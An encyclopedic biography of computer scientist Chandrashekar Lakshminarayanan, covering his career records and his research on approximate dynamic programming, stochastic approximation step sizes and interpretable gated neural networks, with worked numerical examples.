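# Chandrashekar Lakshminarayanan: career and research, from reinforcement learning theory to IIT Madras and its Centre for Responsible AI

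## Education and posts, from Tiruchirappalli to IIT Madras

Chandrashekar Lakshminarayanan is an Indian computer scientist and an assistant professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras) in Chennai. He works on the theory of machine learning. His early papers deal with planning, including how to choose a sequence of good actions when a system has too many possible situations to examine them all, and how to learn such choices from noisy data. Since 2020 he has also studied what neural networks learn, particularly through their internal on/off switches. He aims to design networks whose workings people can understand. The university's Centre for Responsible AI lists him among its people.

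Going by citations, he is better known for his early work. His profile in the Indian researcher database IRINS shows 165 citations in the Scopus index. It lists 93 for a 2018 paper on stochastic approximation (learning by many small, noisy steps) and 3 for his main 2020 paper on neural networks. The real gap is probably narrower, because much of his neural-network research exists only as preprints, which Scopus covers poorly.

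### Degrees and posts

Lakshminarayanan earned his B.Tech, an undergraduate engineering degree, at the National Institute of Technology in Tiruchirappalli (Trichy), Tamil Nadu. His homepage, *Chandrashekar Lakshminarayanan*, lists the degree but not the year or the branch of engineering.

Before his PhD he spent three years as an analog design engineer at Cosmic Circuits, a chip-design company in Bangalore. Analog circuits handle smoothly varying signals, such as the sound from a microphone. Cosmic Circuits opened in 2005 and had more than 75 customers by February 2013, when EEJournal (2013) reported that the American company Cadence was adding Cosmic Circuits' products to its own range. Lakshminarayanan describes the job, without dates, in a first-person note for a conference at the University of Calicut, *Dr. Chandra Shekar Laskhminarayanan* (the misspelling is the university's). He must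 have started in 2005 or later and left by 2014, when he was already publishing doctoral research.

He earned his master's degree and PhD at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore. His biographies do not make clear whether he did the master's before or after his years at Cosmic Circuits. He wrote his doctoral thesis, *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in the Department of Computer Science and Automation under Shalabh Bhatnagar. It covers approximate methods for solving large decision problems and includes an application to pricing small online tasks.

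Lakshminarayanan submitted his thesis in 2015 and left IISc in 2016, the year his biographies give for the degree. The 2018 date on the thesis comes from the university's online repository, which issued its copy on 13 August that year. Using that date for the doctorate would wrongly place it after his time in Canada and London.

From July 2016 to June 2017 he was a postdoctoral fellow in the Department of Computing Science at the University of Alberta, in Canada. His papers with Csaba Szepesvári, a reinforcement learning theorist, start in 2017. In August 2017 he moved to London as a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and stayed until July 2018. His biographies give his title and dates there but not his projects, and his publications from the period do not identify them either. The preprint *Linear Stochastic Approximation*, which he and Szepesvári posted in September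 2017, still lists his address as the University of Alberta.

He returned to India in the summer of 2018 as an assistant professor of computer science and engineering at IIT Palakkad, in Kerala, where he taught lecture and laboratory courses in artificial intelligence. In its *Brief Profiles of Faculty Members*, IIT Palakkad describes him as interested in using AI for education, transportation and weather forecasting. The computer science bibliography dblp, on its page *Chandrashekar Lakshminarayanan*, lists related papers on predicting air quality (2019) and on educational software, including a tutoring algorithm (2022) and a method for tagging mathematics questions by concept (2023).

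While at Palakkad, he also changed his subject to neural networks. He and Amit Vikram Singh set out his approach in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020), where they thank the institute for a seed grant.

The Department of Computer Science and Engineering at IIT Madras announced his arrival on 1 September 2021 in *Chandrashekar Lakshminarayanan joins the department as an assistant professor* (2021). He has been an assistant professor there since.

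### Where the records differ

Lakshminarayanan gives two dates for the start of his post at Palakkad: July 2018 in the Calicut note and August 2018 on his homepage, where he lists the post as ending in August 2021. Either could be right, since he was at DeepMind until some point in July 2018.

The dates in IRINS are further off. The database has two records for him, apparently because nobody merged them when he changed universities. In the Palakkad record, also titled *Dr Chandrashekar Lakshminarayanan*, he stays at Palakkad until December 2021. In the IIT Madras record he starts only in February 2024. Taken together they leave a gap of two years in which he would have had no post at all. The announcement from IIT Madras dates from the time of the move and agrees with his homepage, so September 2021 is the date to use. (The Palakkad record also includes Lakshminarayanan of IIT Madras among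 his own co-authors.)

IIT Madras pages differ on which department he belongs to. The Centre for Responsible AI's page, *Chandrasekhar Lakshminarayanan*, places him in the Department of Data Science and AI. The Department of Computer Science and Engineering lists him among its *Current Faculty Members*. The Robert Bosch Centre, a data science and AI centre at the same university, also places him in Computer Science and Engineering in its profile, *Chandra Shekar Lakshminarayanan*.

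The confusion probably comes from the Wadhwani School of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence, which IIT Madras founded in 2024 to bring together faculty who already worked in the area. The School lists him among its *Core-Faculty*, on a page with a 2026 copyright line, but its own profile of him, *Chandrashekar Lakshminarayanan*, gives his department as Computer Science and Engineering. That profile appears to be the most recent official one. Several colleagues, including Balaraman Ravindran and Mitesh Khapra, are on the faculty lists of both the School and the department. Computer Science and Engineering is therefore the safer answer for his department, with the School as a further affiliation.

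The spelling of his name causes more practical trouble, because a search for one form can miss papers under another. His homepage and main dblp entry use "Chandrashekar Lakshminarayanan". But he appears as "Chandrashekar L" on Chandrashekar and Bhatnagar (2014), *Approximate dynamic programming with (min,+) linear function approximation for Markov decision processes*, where a reader could mistake his first name for his surname. A 2015 preprint splits the surname into "Lakshmi Narayanan". Several papers, including one at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, split the first name into "Chandra Shekar". On Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, he is "Chandrashekhar", with an extra h.

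Institutions also spell his name differently. The Centre for Responsible AI uses "Chandrasekhar" in its heading and "Chandra Shekar" in the text below it, IIT Palakkad drops the final n of the surname, and the Indian government's science portal lists him as "Dr. C. Lakshminarayanan" in a project entry, *Deep learning & reinforcement learning*. The dblp page lists most of the published variants. His ORCID, a permanent number that identifies a researcher regardless of spelling, is 0000-0002-3570-7175, according to the page *Chandrashekar Lakshminarayanan* on the bibliography site CSAuthors.

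### The ideas behind the research

A small milk shop can illustrate most of the research. Each morning its shelf is either stocked or bare. On a stocked day the shop earns 100 rupees, and customers have an even chance of clearing the shelf, leaving it bare the next morning. On a bare day the owner can either wait, which costs nothing but leaves the shelf bare, or pay 40 rupees for a delivery that fills it by the next morning.

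This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice. It has states (stocked, bare), actions (wait, order), a reward for each action, and probabilities for what happens next. "Markov" means those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the shop got there. In his thesis, Lakshminarayanan points to such problems in engineering, science and economics.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. "Order whenever the shelf is bare" is a policy, and so is "never order". To compare them, the owner needs to add up rewards over the future, and the usual way is to discount them, so that later money counts for less. Suppose a rupee tomorrow is worth 0.8 of a rupee today. The value function then gives, for each state, the expected total of discounted rewards under a policy. For the policy of always ordering, the values are 300 rupees from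 a stocked shelf and 200 from a bare one, and it is easy to check that they fit together:

- Stocked: 100 + 0.8 × (½ × 300 + ½ × 200) = 300
- Bare: −40 + 0.8 × 300 = 200

Each line sets the value of a state equal to today's reward plus the discounted average value of tomorrow's state. Exact methods for solving an MDP build on this relation, called the Bellman equation. Under the policy of never ordering, a bare shelf is worth nothing and a stocked one about 167 rupees. Ordering is the best possible policy here, so 300 and 200 make up the optimal value function.

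With two states, the calculations are short enough to do by hand. But a shop with 100 products, each at one of ten stock levels, has 10<sup>100</sup> states, more than any computer could list. Real problems are often this large, so in his doctoral work Lakshminarayanan studied how good a policy an approximate value function can guarantee when the exact one can't be computed.

Besides size, another obstacle is that a real owner does not know the chance of selling out is one half and has only each day's experience to go on. Reinforcement learning means learning a good policy from such samples instead of from a full model.

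Suppose a shop owner guesses that a stocked shelf is worth 250 rupees and a bare one 200. Today the shop earns 100 rupees and sells out. Going by this one day, a stocked shelf was worth 100 + 0.8 × 200 = 260 rupees. A single day is weak evidence, so the owner moves the guess only a tenth of the way, from 250 to 251. Over many days, with suitable step sizes, the guesses settle near the true values. The theory of stochastic approximation, where Lakshminarayanan did his most cited work, covers how large the steps should be and whether the guesses settle at all.

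The title of Lakshminarayanan's thesis includes both "approximate dynamic programming" and "reinforcement learning". The lecture slides *Approximate Dynamic Programming*, from MIT OpenCourseWare, use the two terms for the same broad research area, which grew out of both artificial intelligence and control theory. People tend to say "reinforcement learning" when the emphasis is on samples.

Until 2018, Lakshminarayanan published almost entirely on Markov decision processes and stochastic approximation algorithms. From 2020, his main papers were on neural networks and what their internal gates learn.

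A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training means showing the network many examples and adjusting the weights a little each time to reduce its error.

Suppose the shop owner wants a network to predict milk sales from the temperature. One unit subtracts 25 degrees from the forecast, so a forecast of 30 degrees gives 5 and a forecast of 20 gives −5. The unit then applies the most common rule, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. It therefore outputs 5 on the hot day and 0 on the cool one. If the final layer doubles this output and adds 20, it predicts sales of 30 cartons on the hot day and 20 on the cool one.

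Lakshminarayanan's later work depends on another way of describing the same calculation. Rao and colleagues describe a ReLU as multiplying its input by a gate that is either on or off. The gate is on for the hot day, so the output is 5 × 1, and off for the cool day, so the output is −5 × 0. The gate determines whether hot weather enters the prediction, and the weights determine how many cartons to add.

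Gates change during training too. If training moves the threshold from 25 degrees to 28, the gate for a 27-degree day switches from on to off. In *Explicitising The Implicit Intrepretability of Deep Neural Networks Via Duality* (2022), Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Arun Rajkumar cite earlier experiments in which learning the gates was the key to good performance.

With one unit, the gate is easy to understand because it is on when the day is warmer than 25 degrees. A network with many layers is much harder to understand, because a gate in a later layer depends on numbers that have passed through other gates. Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study a design that removes the ReLUs from the part of the network that sets the gates. Every gate, however deep, then compares a weighted sum of the original inputs with a threshold, as the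 shop's gate does with the temperature.

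## Planning and learning in large decision problems

Lakshminarayanan's doctoral and postdoctoral work covers both planning in very large problems and learning from noisy samples.

### The linear program

One exact way to solve a Markov decision process is linear programming, which means making a weighted sum of unknowns as small as possible subject to linear inequalities. Here the unknowns are the values of the states. Each pair of state and action gives one inequality: the state must be worth at least the action's reward plus the discounted average value of tomorrow's state. If J stands for value, the milk shop has three:

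- Stocked: J(stocked) ≥ 100 + 0.8 × (½ J(stocked) + ½ J(bare))
- Bare, waiting: J(bare) ≥ 0.8 × J(bare)
- Bare, ordering: J(bare) ≥ −40 + 0.8 × J(stocked)

Many pairs of values satisfy all three, including 1,000 and 1,000. The smallest such pair, 300 and 200, is the optimal value function. In general, the problem is to minimise c·J subject to J ≥ g_a + αP_aJ for every action a. Here c is a list of positive weights on the states, g_a holds the rewards of action a, P_a its transition probabilities, and α is the discount factor (0.8 in the shop).

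For the shop with 100 products, this program would have 10<sup>100</sup> unknowns, one for each state. In 1985 Schweitzer and Seidmann proposed the approximate linear program (ALP). The user picks a few basis functions, such as the total stock or the number of empty shelves, and solves only for their weights in a weighted sum. With 20 basis functions, the ALP has 20 unknowns, however many states there are.

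In 2003 de Farias and Van Roy proved that if the basis functions can form a constant, the ALP's error, averaged over the states with weights c, is at most 2ε/(1−α), where ε is the largest error at any state of the best weighted sum of basis functions. So a user who finds good basis functions can leave the solver to choose their weights. The bound grows as α rises and the future counts for more, reaching 200ε at α = 0.99.

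But the ALP still has one constraint for every pair of state and action, far too many for a shop with 100 products.

### Merging the constraints

Lakshminarayanan and Bhatnagar (2015), in *A Generalized Reduced Linear Program for Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the linear program's many constraints with a smaller set, each a weighted sum of the original constraints with nonnegative weights. Any solution that satisfies the original constraints also satisfies the new ones, but a solution that satisfies the new ones may violate the originals, so the reduced program's minimum can be lower than the original's.

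A problem with two states and one action shows the danger of combining constraints. State 1 gives a reward of 1 and stays where it is. State 2 gives a reward of 0 and moves to state 1. With α = 0.5, the true values are 2 and 1. If the only basis function is a constant, both states must get the same value r. The constraints are then r ≥ 1 + 0.5r and r ≥ 0.5r, and the ALP gives r = 2. Adding the constraints gives 2r ≥ 1 + r, and r falls to 1, half the true value of state 1. If the second constraint has nine times the weight of the first, r falls to 0.2. Dropping the second constraint would have left r at 2, so the result depends heavily on the weights.

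De Farias and Van Roy had already suggested in 2004 keeping only a random sample of the constraints. They proved that this works with high probability if the user samples states about as often as an optimal policy would visit them, but nobody knows those frequencies before solving the problem. In *A Linearly Relaxed Approximate Linear Program for Markov Decision Processes*, Lakshminarayanan, Bhatnagar and Szepesvári (2017) point out that with any other sampling distribution, the guarantee weakens as the mismatch grows, and that the user generally can't control the mismatch. Dropping constraints can also leave the program with no minimum. De Farias and Van Roy prevented this by confining the weights to a bounded set, but their error bound grows with the worst approximation anywhere in that set.

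The 2015 paper bounds the error for any choice of merged constraints. The bound is deterministic and does not refer to the optimal policy. The error is at most (6ε + 2δ)/(1−α), where δ measures how much the merging loosens the program. The three authors made δ easier to interpret in the later paper, published in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2018. They compared two numbers for each state. The first is the lowest value that a weighted sum of basis functions can give the state while staying at or above the true values everywhere. The second is the lowest value it can give when only the merged version of that requirement applies. The largest gap between the two is δ. In its simplest form, their bound is 2(2.5ε + δ)/(1−α).

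In the two-state example, adding the constraints together makes ε and δ both 0.5 and the bound 7, although no true value exceeds 2. The bound is too loose to certify an answer like this one and is more useful for choosing which constraints to keep.

The guidance is to keep the constraints of a few representative states, chosen so that every other state's list of basis-function values is a sum of the representatives' lists with non-negative coefficients. If those coefficients are modest, δ is at most a modest multiple of ε. When the basis functions sort the states into k groups, one representative per group is enough. But with the basis functions 1, s and s², where s is the state's number, the user has to keep every state's constraints.

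The preprint's displayed formula for the merged program multiplies the rewards by the approximate values. The right side should be g_a + αP_aΦr, where Φr is the weighted sum of basis functions. The theorem also needs a restriction, because it can fail when the user merges constraints belonging to different actions. Take a single state with two actions, with rewards 1 and 0, and again α = 0.5. The true value is 2, and a constant fits it exactly, so ε and δ are both zero and the theorem's error bound is zero. But adding the two constraints gives r = 1. The bound holds if the user keeps a separate constraint for each action in the chosen states.

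Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated queue with 1,000 possible lengths and four service speeds, small enough to solve exactly for comparison. They estimated each state's value from the constraints of that state and about five others spread evenly along the queue. The resulting policy performed almost as well as the optimal one. Random sampling did somewhat worse, even from the idealised distribution. They used polynomial basis functions, which do not meet the geometric condition, so the theory does not explain why the method worked here. They tested only this one small queue and left larger problems to future work.

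### Cooperating agents

Lakshminarayanan returned to the ALP in a paper on teams of agents. Ten agents with five possible moves each have nearly ten million joint moves, too many to compare in every state. Dimitri Bertsekas had proposed letting the agents improve their policies one at a time while the others hold theirs fixed, which cuts the comparisons to 50 per state. His method still needed the exact value function. In *Approximate Linear Programming for Decentralized Policy Iteration*, Mandal, Lakshminarayanan and Bhatnagar used an ALP to estimate that function instead. The paper was released as a preprint in 2023 and published in *Systems & Control Letters* in 2025.

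They proved that one round of improvement can raise the team's expected cost by at most β/(1−α), where β is the largest error in the estimated values of the current policy. This bound does not guarantee that the team ends up near the best joint policy.

In one test, two spiders chased two flies on a grid of 16 squares. With discounted costs, the new method took 25.6 seconds and the exact method took 485.3; with a fixed time limit, they took 100.4 and 900.9 seconds. On a grid of 2,500 squares with five agents and discounted rewards, the new method's average reward was slightly lower than the exact method's (24.56 against 24.94), but it needed 200 iterations instead of 4,500. The program has one constraint for every joint state, without the merging used in his earlier papers, so large teams would again produce too many constraints.

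### Two other projects from the doctorate

An ALP combines basis functions by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. In (min,+) algebra, taking the minimum replaces addition, and addition replaces multiplication, so one instead adds a weight to each basis function and takes the minimum. Other researchers had used this algebra for control problems without randomness, which are linear in it. Although discounted Markov decision processes are not linear in this algebra, Lakshminarayanan used it to develop two approximation methods for them in his thesis, *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning*. He proved that the methods converge and bounded the performance of the policies they produce.

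The thesis also has a practical application to crowdsourcing, in which companies post small online jobs, such as labelling images or digitising forms, to a large pool of workers. Some jobs attract few workers, so completion times vary widely. This is a problem for a company that needs, say, 90% of a batch done by a deadline. The price of a job affects how soon workers finish it, so Lakshminarayanan treated pricing as a Markov decision process and computed a policy for setting prices. The policy made completion times predictable both in simulations and in trials on real jobs.

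### Learning at two speeds

The rest of the thesis deals with learning from samples. Actor-critic algorithms, a large family in reinforcement learning, keep one set of numbers that defines the policy (the actor) and another that estimates how good the current policy is (the critic). The actor usually takes much smaller steps than the critic so that the critic's estimates can keep up with the changing policy.

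Proofs that such a scheme converges generally need both sets of numbers to stay bounded, a property called stability. Each part can be stable alone without the whole scheme being stable. Suppose the critic's number x moves toward 2y, while the actor's number y moves more slowly toward x. If either number is held fixed, the other settles. But when both move, x soon reaches 2y, y moves toward that larger value, and the two grow without limit. If x moves toward y/2 instead, both shrink to zero. In this example, stability depends on whether the slow update of y is stable once x has settled at its value for the current y.

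When Lakshminarayanan wrote his thesis, researchers had not properly worked out which conditions guarantee that algorithms with two step-size schedules are stable. He gave sufficient conditions and showed that a widely used actor-critic algorithm meets them. He and Bhatnagar published a stability criterion in the journal *Automatica* in 2017.

### One step size for many problems

His most cited paper, written with Szepesvári, is about a simpler scheme with a single step size. Many learning methods amount to solving a linear equation Aθ = b from noisy samples A_t and b_t. After each sample, the learner makes the update

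θ ← θ + α(b_t − A_tθ)

where α is now the step size, not the discount factor. The shop owner who moved a guess a tenth of the way toward each day's evidence was doing this with α = 0.1. That method is TD(0), the basic form of temporal-difference learning.

A constant step size corrects a bad first guess quickly, but the guesses never settle because each new sample shifts them. The remedy, which goes back to Ruppert and to Polyak and Juditsky, is to keep the same updates but report the average of all the guesses so far.

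In the simplest case, A is exactly 1, the noise in b_t has variance 1, and α = 0.1. The variance of the latest guess then levels off at 0.01/0.19, or about 0.053. The variance of the average falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of samples, and is about 0.001 after 1,000 samples. At that point, a typical error is about 0.03 for the average and 0.23 for the latest guess.

Lakshminarayanan and Szepesvári proved that this 1/t rate holds widely. For a small enough α, the expected squared error of the average is at most a constant times

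‖θ₀ − θ\*‖²/(t+1)² + v²/(t+1)

where θ₀ is the first guess, θ\* is the solution and v² reflects the noise. The effect of a bad start therefore fades faster than the effect of noise. The samples must be independent with finite variance, and the eigenvalues of A must have positive real parts, which ensures that small enough steps would reach the solution if there were no noise. Polyak and Juditsky had proved a similar result for noise in b alone. The new proof also allows noise in A, as TD(0) requires.

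How small α must be depends on the problem, which the user does not know in advance. For least-squares regression, Bach and Moulines had shown in 2013 that a bound on the size of the data is enough to choose a step size. Lakshminarayanan and Szepesvári asked how far this extends, and found that in general it does not. Their counterexample is a family of matrices that make θ circle the solution while drifting slightly inward. With a circling strength of 1 and an inward pull of 0.01, any α above about 0.02 sends the guesses spiralling outward. With a pull of 0.001, the limit is about 0.002. The pull can be as weak as one likes, so no fixed α works for the whole family. (The paper's formula for the growth rate contains a slip, but the conclusion stands.)

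For narrower classes, one step size does work:

| Class of problems | Step size that works for all |
|---|---|
| Bounded data, eigenvalues of A with positive real parts | None |
| A symmetric, with eigenvalues above 0 and at most 1, and noise only in b | Any α between 0 and 1 |
| TD(0) on data from the policy under evaluation, feature vectors no longer than B | 1/B² |
| A variant of gradient TD (GTD) that can also use data from another policy, d parameters, entries of A_t at most B | 1/(2B²d) |

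A state's features are its basis-function values, so the user can usually calculate B in advance. The TD(0) result also requires the features of the current and next states to have the same second moments, which holds once the system has reached its long-run behaviour.

A step size that works for a whole class of problems does not guarantee a single error bound for that class. In the symmetric class, every problem eventually reaches the 1/t rate, but at any time some problem with A close to zero has barely begun to settle and is still accumulating noise. For TD(0), the constant in front of 1/t also depends on the problem. Regression avoids this because its usual error measure gives little weight to directions in which A is small, and the noise is also small in those directions.

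Lakshminarayanan and Szepesvári were more pessimistic about reinforcement learning in their 2017 preprint than in the published paper. They concluded in the preprint that bounds on the data are not enough to choose a step size for reinforcement learning, and instead offered a rule of thumb, which was to start with a large step size and halve it whenever the averages start to diverge. The 2018 version is the one to cite, as it contains the positive results for TD(0) and GTD.

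In that version they also tested the recommended step sizes on mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. Every run was stable, though GTD was much slower than TD(0). On another standard problem, designed to make TD(0) diverge, their single step size for GTD did better than a pair of step sizes from earlier work.

### Later results on averaging

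The 2018 theorem's biggest limitation is that it assumes independent samples, as if the shop owner drew days at random from an old ledger. In a running shop, each day depends on the one before. *Finite-Time High-Probability Bounds for Polyak–Ruppert Averaged Iterates of Linear Stochastic Approximation* keeps the fixed step size and the averaging but also covers dependent data like this. It bounds the chance of a large error as well as the average error.

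Lee and Orabona (2026), in *A Single Stepsize Suffices for Unprojected Linear TD(0)*, also dealt with linked data, but used averaged TD(0) with a single schedule of shrinking steps instead of a constant step size. Over T steps, the error falls as 1/T when the problem is well conditioned, and otherwise at least about as fast as 1/√T. The user need not know which case applies, but does need to know roughly how quickly the influence of the system's past states fades.

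Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) question the averaging itself in *Towards Parameter-Free Temporal Difference Learning*, noting that practitioners typically do not average. The alternative is to shrink the step size exponentially, to 1/T of its starting value over T steps. With independent samples, the last guess then does about as well as the average would, apart from a logarithmic factor, but the user has to fix T in advance.

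Averaging makes it easier to put a margin of error on the answer. *On Linear Stochastic Approximation* (2020) proves that, with a fixed step size, the error of the average follows a bell curve in the long run. How soon a user can rely on the bell curve depends on how quickly the error's actual distribution approaches it. Earlier bounds on the gap between the two shrank as n<sup>−1/4</sup> for averaging and n<sup>−1/3</sup> for TD learning, where n is the number of samples. *Sharp Gaussian approximation for Polyak–Ruppert averaged linear stochastic approximation* (2026) improves the best earlier exponent for independent data.

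These results are consistent with the 2018 theorem, but a method with a low average error can still occasionally make large errors. According to *Concentration of General Stochastic Approximation Under Heavy-Tailed Markovian Noise* (2026), averaging can make very large errors more likely than they would be with an unaveraged method whose steps shrink suitably. The risk is greatest when a single noisy update can push the estimate away from the solution, and averaging may then be the wrong choice.

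## Gates in neural networks and the case for interpretable design

In an ordinary ReLU network, the same weights carry the signal and decide which gates are on, so it is hard to separate what the gates learn from what the weights learn. In 2020, Lakshminarayanan and Amit Vikram Singh set out to measure how much of a network's learning is in the gates. To do this, they treated the network as a collection of paths rather than a stack of layers.

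### Paths through a network

One example is a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output. The first ReLU has weights (1, 1) and the second (1, −1). The output is 2 times the first ReLU's result plus 5 times the second's. For the input (1, 2), the first ReLU receives 1 + 2 = 3 and is on, while the second receives 1 − 2 = −1 and is off. The output is therefore 2 × 3 + 5 × 0 = 6.

A path runs from one input through one ReLU to the output, so this network has four:

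| Path | Gate | Neural path feature (signal × gate) | Neural path value (product of weights) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input, first ReLU | On | 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Second input, first ReLU | On | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 |
| First input, second ReLU | Off | 0 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0 |
| Second input, second ReLU | Off | 0 | −1 × 5 = −5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 6, the network's output. In *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh show that the output of a fully connected ReLU network of any depth is also the sum of its path contributions. The path features contain everything about the gates, and the path values contain only weights.

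For a second input, (2, 1), both ReLUs are on, the path features are (2, 1, 2, 1) and the output is 11. The neural path kernel (NPK) measures how similar the two inputs' path features are by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results: 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 0 + 0 = 4. A shortcut is to multiply the inner product of the inputs (also 4) by the number of paths from any one input node that are active for both inputs. Here there is one such path, through the first ReLU. If the second ReLU had also been on for both inputs, the NPK would have been 8.

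The shortcut is useful because real networks have so many paths. One network in the 2020 paper, which recognises handwritten digits, has four hidden layers of 128 units each and about 210 billion paths. One can find the number of shared paths without checking each path, by counting the units in each layer that are on for both inputs and multiplying the counts.

### Separating the gates from the weights

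The deep gated network (DGN) is a pair of networks with the same layout. The gating network processes the input, and its ReLUs turn on or off as usual. Each unit in the weight network takes its on/off state from its counterpart in the gating network, passing on its own weighted sum when on and blocking it when off. A researcher can therefore freeze the gates and train only the weights, or copy the gates from a trained network and train new weights from scratch.

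Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz had already decoupled gates from weights in 2019, in networks with one hidden layer. They hypothesized that ReLU networks work well mainly because of their trained weights, and in their tests an ordinary ReLU network was only marginally better than one with decoupled gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh extended the decoupling to networks of any depth and attributed their performance mainly to the gates.

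Their main theorem covers a DGN with fixed gates, whose weights start at +σ or −σ at random, independently of the gates. As the layers become infinitely wide,

NTK → d · σ<sup>2(d−1)</sup> · NPK

where d is the number of layers of weights. The NTK, or neural tangent kernel, measures how much a small training step on one example changes the output for another. The factor d appears because each path has d weights, and the power of σ comes from the other d − 1 weights on the path when one of them changes. Earlier researchers had shown that the NTK determines what an infinitely wide network learns. So if the gates are fixed, they affect learning only through the number of paths that each pair of inputs shares.

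Real networks are not infinitely wide and their gates change during training, so the theorem can't show how much the gates learn. For that, Lakshminarayanan and Singh ran experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used a network with four convolutional layers and global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image. They trained it with Adam, a common training algorithm, and averaged five runs:

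| Gates | Test accuracy in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Random and fixed | 67.1% |
| Learnt in a separate gating network, alongside the weights | 77.1% |
| Copied from a trained network, with the weights retrained from scratch | 79.7% |
| Ordinary ReLU network | 80.3% |

Copying the gates closed about 95% of the gap between random gates and the ordinary network. Gates copied earlier in training did worse, at 72% after ten passes through the data. An infinitely wide network of this kind, whose gates effectively do not learn, had scored 77.4% in earlier work. Lakshminarayanan and Singh concluded that learning in the gates explains why ordinary networks do better than their infinitely wide versions, and that almost all the useful information is in the gates.

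The second conclusion depends on the network. Without the pooling layer, and with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, random gates gave 58.9%, copied gates 63.1% and the ordinary network 67.0%. The copied gates closed only about half of the gap between random gates and the ordinary network.

### From a tool to a design

In 2020 Lakshminarayanan and Singh described the DGN as an idealised model for studying gates, not as a replacement for ordinary networks. They wrote that the path view makes the inner workings of networks interpretable, but they had not yet designed a network to be interpretable.

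Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022) began *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality* with two experiments on the DGN. In the first, only the gating network received the image, and the weight network received a constant input of ones. In the second, they also shuffled the layers, so that gates computed in the first layer could control the third, and trained the weights in that arrangement.

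Neither change lowered accuracy much. On CIFAR-10, the standard image network VGG scored 93.6%, while its DGN scored 93.4% with constant input and 93.5% with constant input and shuffled layers. For ResNet, another standard network, the corresponding figures were 94.0%, 93.9% and 93.5%.

The NPK gives a reason. If two inputs share three active units in one layer and two in the next, they share six paths from each input node, and swapping the layers doesn't change that number. Replacing the image with ones removes the inner product of the images from the kernel but leaves the count of shared paths.

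Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argued that researchers should look for meaning only in the gating network. Their reason was that early layers of an image network are usually thought to detect simple features, such as edges, which later layers combine into shapes and objects, and it is hard to see how the weight network could do this with no image and its layers out of order.

The gating network of a DGN still has ReLUs, so they proposed the deep linearly gated network (DLGN), which removes them and gives every gate a straight boundary between on and off. Suppose a gate in the second layer adds the signals from the two units in the small example. Without ReLUs, the sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, so the gate is on exactly when the first input is positive. With ReLUs, the gate would be on whenever either signal was positive, and its boundary would have a corner.

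The design is slightly older than the 2022 paper. *Disentangling DNNs with ReLUs using duality* (2021) already includes the DLGN and its constant input.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared several versions based on VGG:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear network, no gates | 37.8% | 15.4% |
| DLGN | 87.0% | 61.5% |
| Linear network with max-pooling, no gates | 88.3% | 61.8% |
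| DLGN with max-pooling | 92.1% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary VGG | 93.6% | 73.4% |

(The paper's text swaps the two datasets when it gives the best DLGN's scores. Its table has them the right way round.)

The best DLGN comes close to VGG on CIFAR-10, but it relies on max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of a group of neighbouring signals. Max-pooling is not linear, so the gates after it no longer have straight boundaries. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues consider it a benign exception because it only selects among signals, and they suggest interpreting it separately. However, a linear network with max-pooling and no gates did slightly better than the DLGN without max-pooling. The fully linear gating network, which is the easiest to interpret, trails VGG by 6.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on CIFAR-100.

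### Is it enough to read the gates?

The weights of a particular trained network still matter when explaining its answers, even though the experiments with constant input and shuffled layers show that many different weight networks can learn to work with the same gates. In the small example, suppose the second ReLU's output weight were −5 instead of 5. No gate would change for either input, but the output for (2, 1) would fall from 11 to 1. Someone who saw only the gates would know which paths were active, but not whether they raised or lowered the output.

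Lakshminarayanan and colleagues accept that the weight network is crucial for accuracy. Their case for the DLGN is mainly about faithfulness and draws on computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that people should build models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterward. Such explanations often use a simpler model that computes its answers differently from the original, so they can be wrong about why the original gave an answer. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues say the DLGN avoids this problem because it comes from a principled rearrangement of a ReLU network's own computations.

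This is a good reply for the DLGN itself, since it really uses these gates. But the ordinary network it would replace has different gates, so the DLGN's gates can't explain that network's decisions. A faithful description can also be too complicated to follow. None of the DLGN papers tests whether people who see the gates can predict a network's answers or find its mistakes.

### Half-spaces

The later papers look more closely at what the gates learn. A gate with a straight boundary is on everywhere on one side of that boundary, a region called a half-space. A path is active only where all its gates are on, so Yadav and colleagues describe each path as a simple expert for the region where its half-spaces overlap. That region is always a single piece without dents, whereas a path's active region in an ordinary ReLU network can be several separate pieces.

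They also dealt with part of the problem of the weights. With constant input, each path in a DLGN has one fixed value, and the output is the sum of the values of the active paths, so one can read off exactly what a path contributes. The difficulty is the number of paths. A DLGN with five layers of 16 units has 80 gates but about a million paths.

Yadav and colleagues trained a network of this size on points around a circle to predict a quantity that varied slowly on one half and quickly on the other. Early in training, far more paths became active on the slow half than on the fast one, and an ordinary ReLU network showed the same pattern. In the DLGN, they could trace this to many gates, especially in the last layer, having settled on nearly the same half-space. With random fixed gates, training took more than 2,000 passes through the data instead of about 200.

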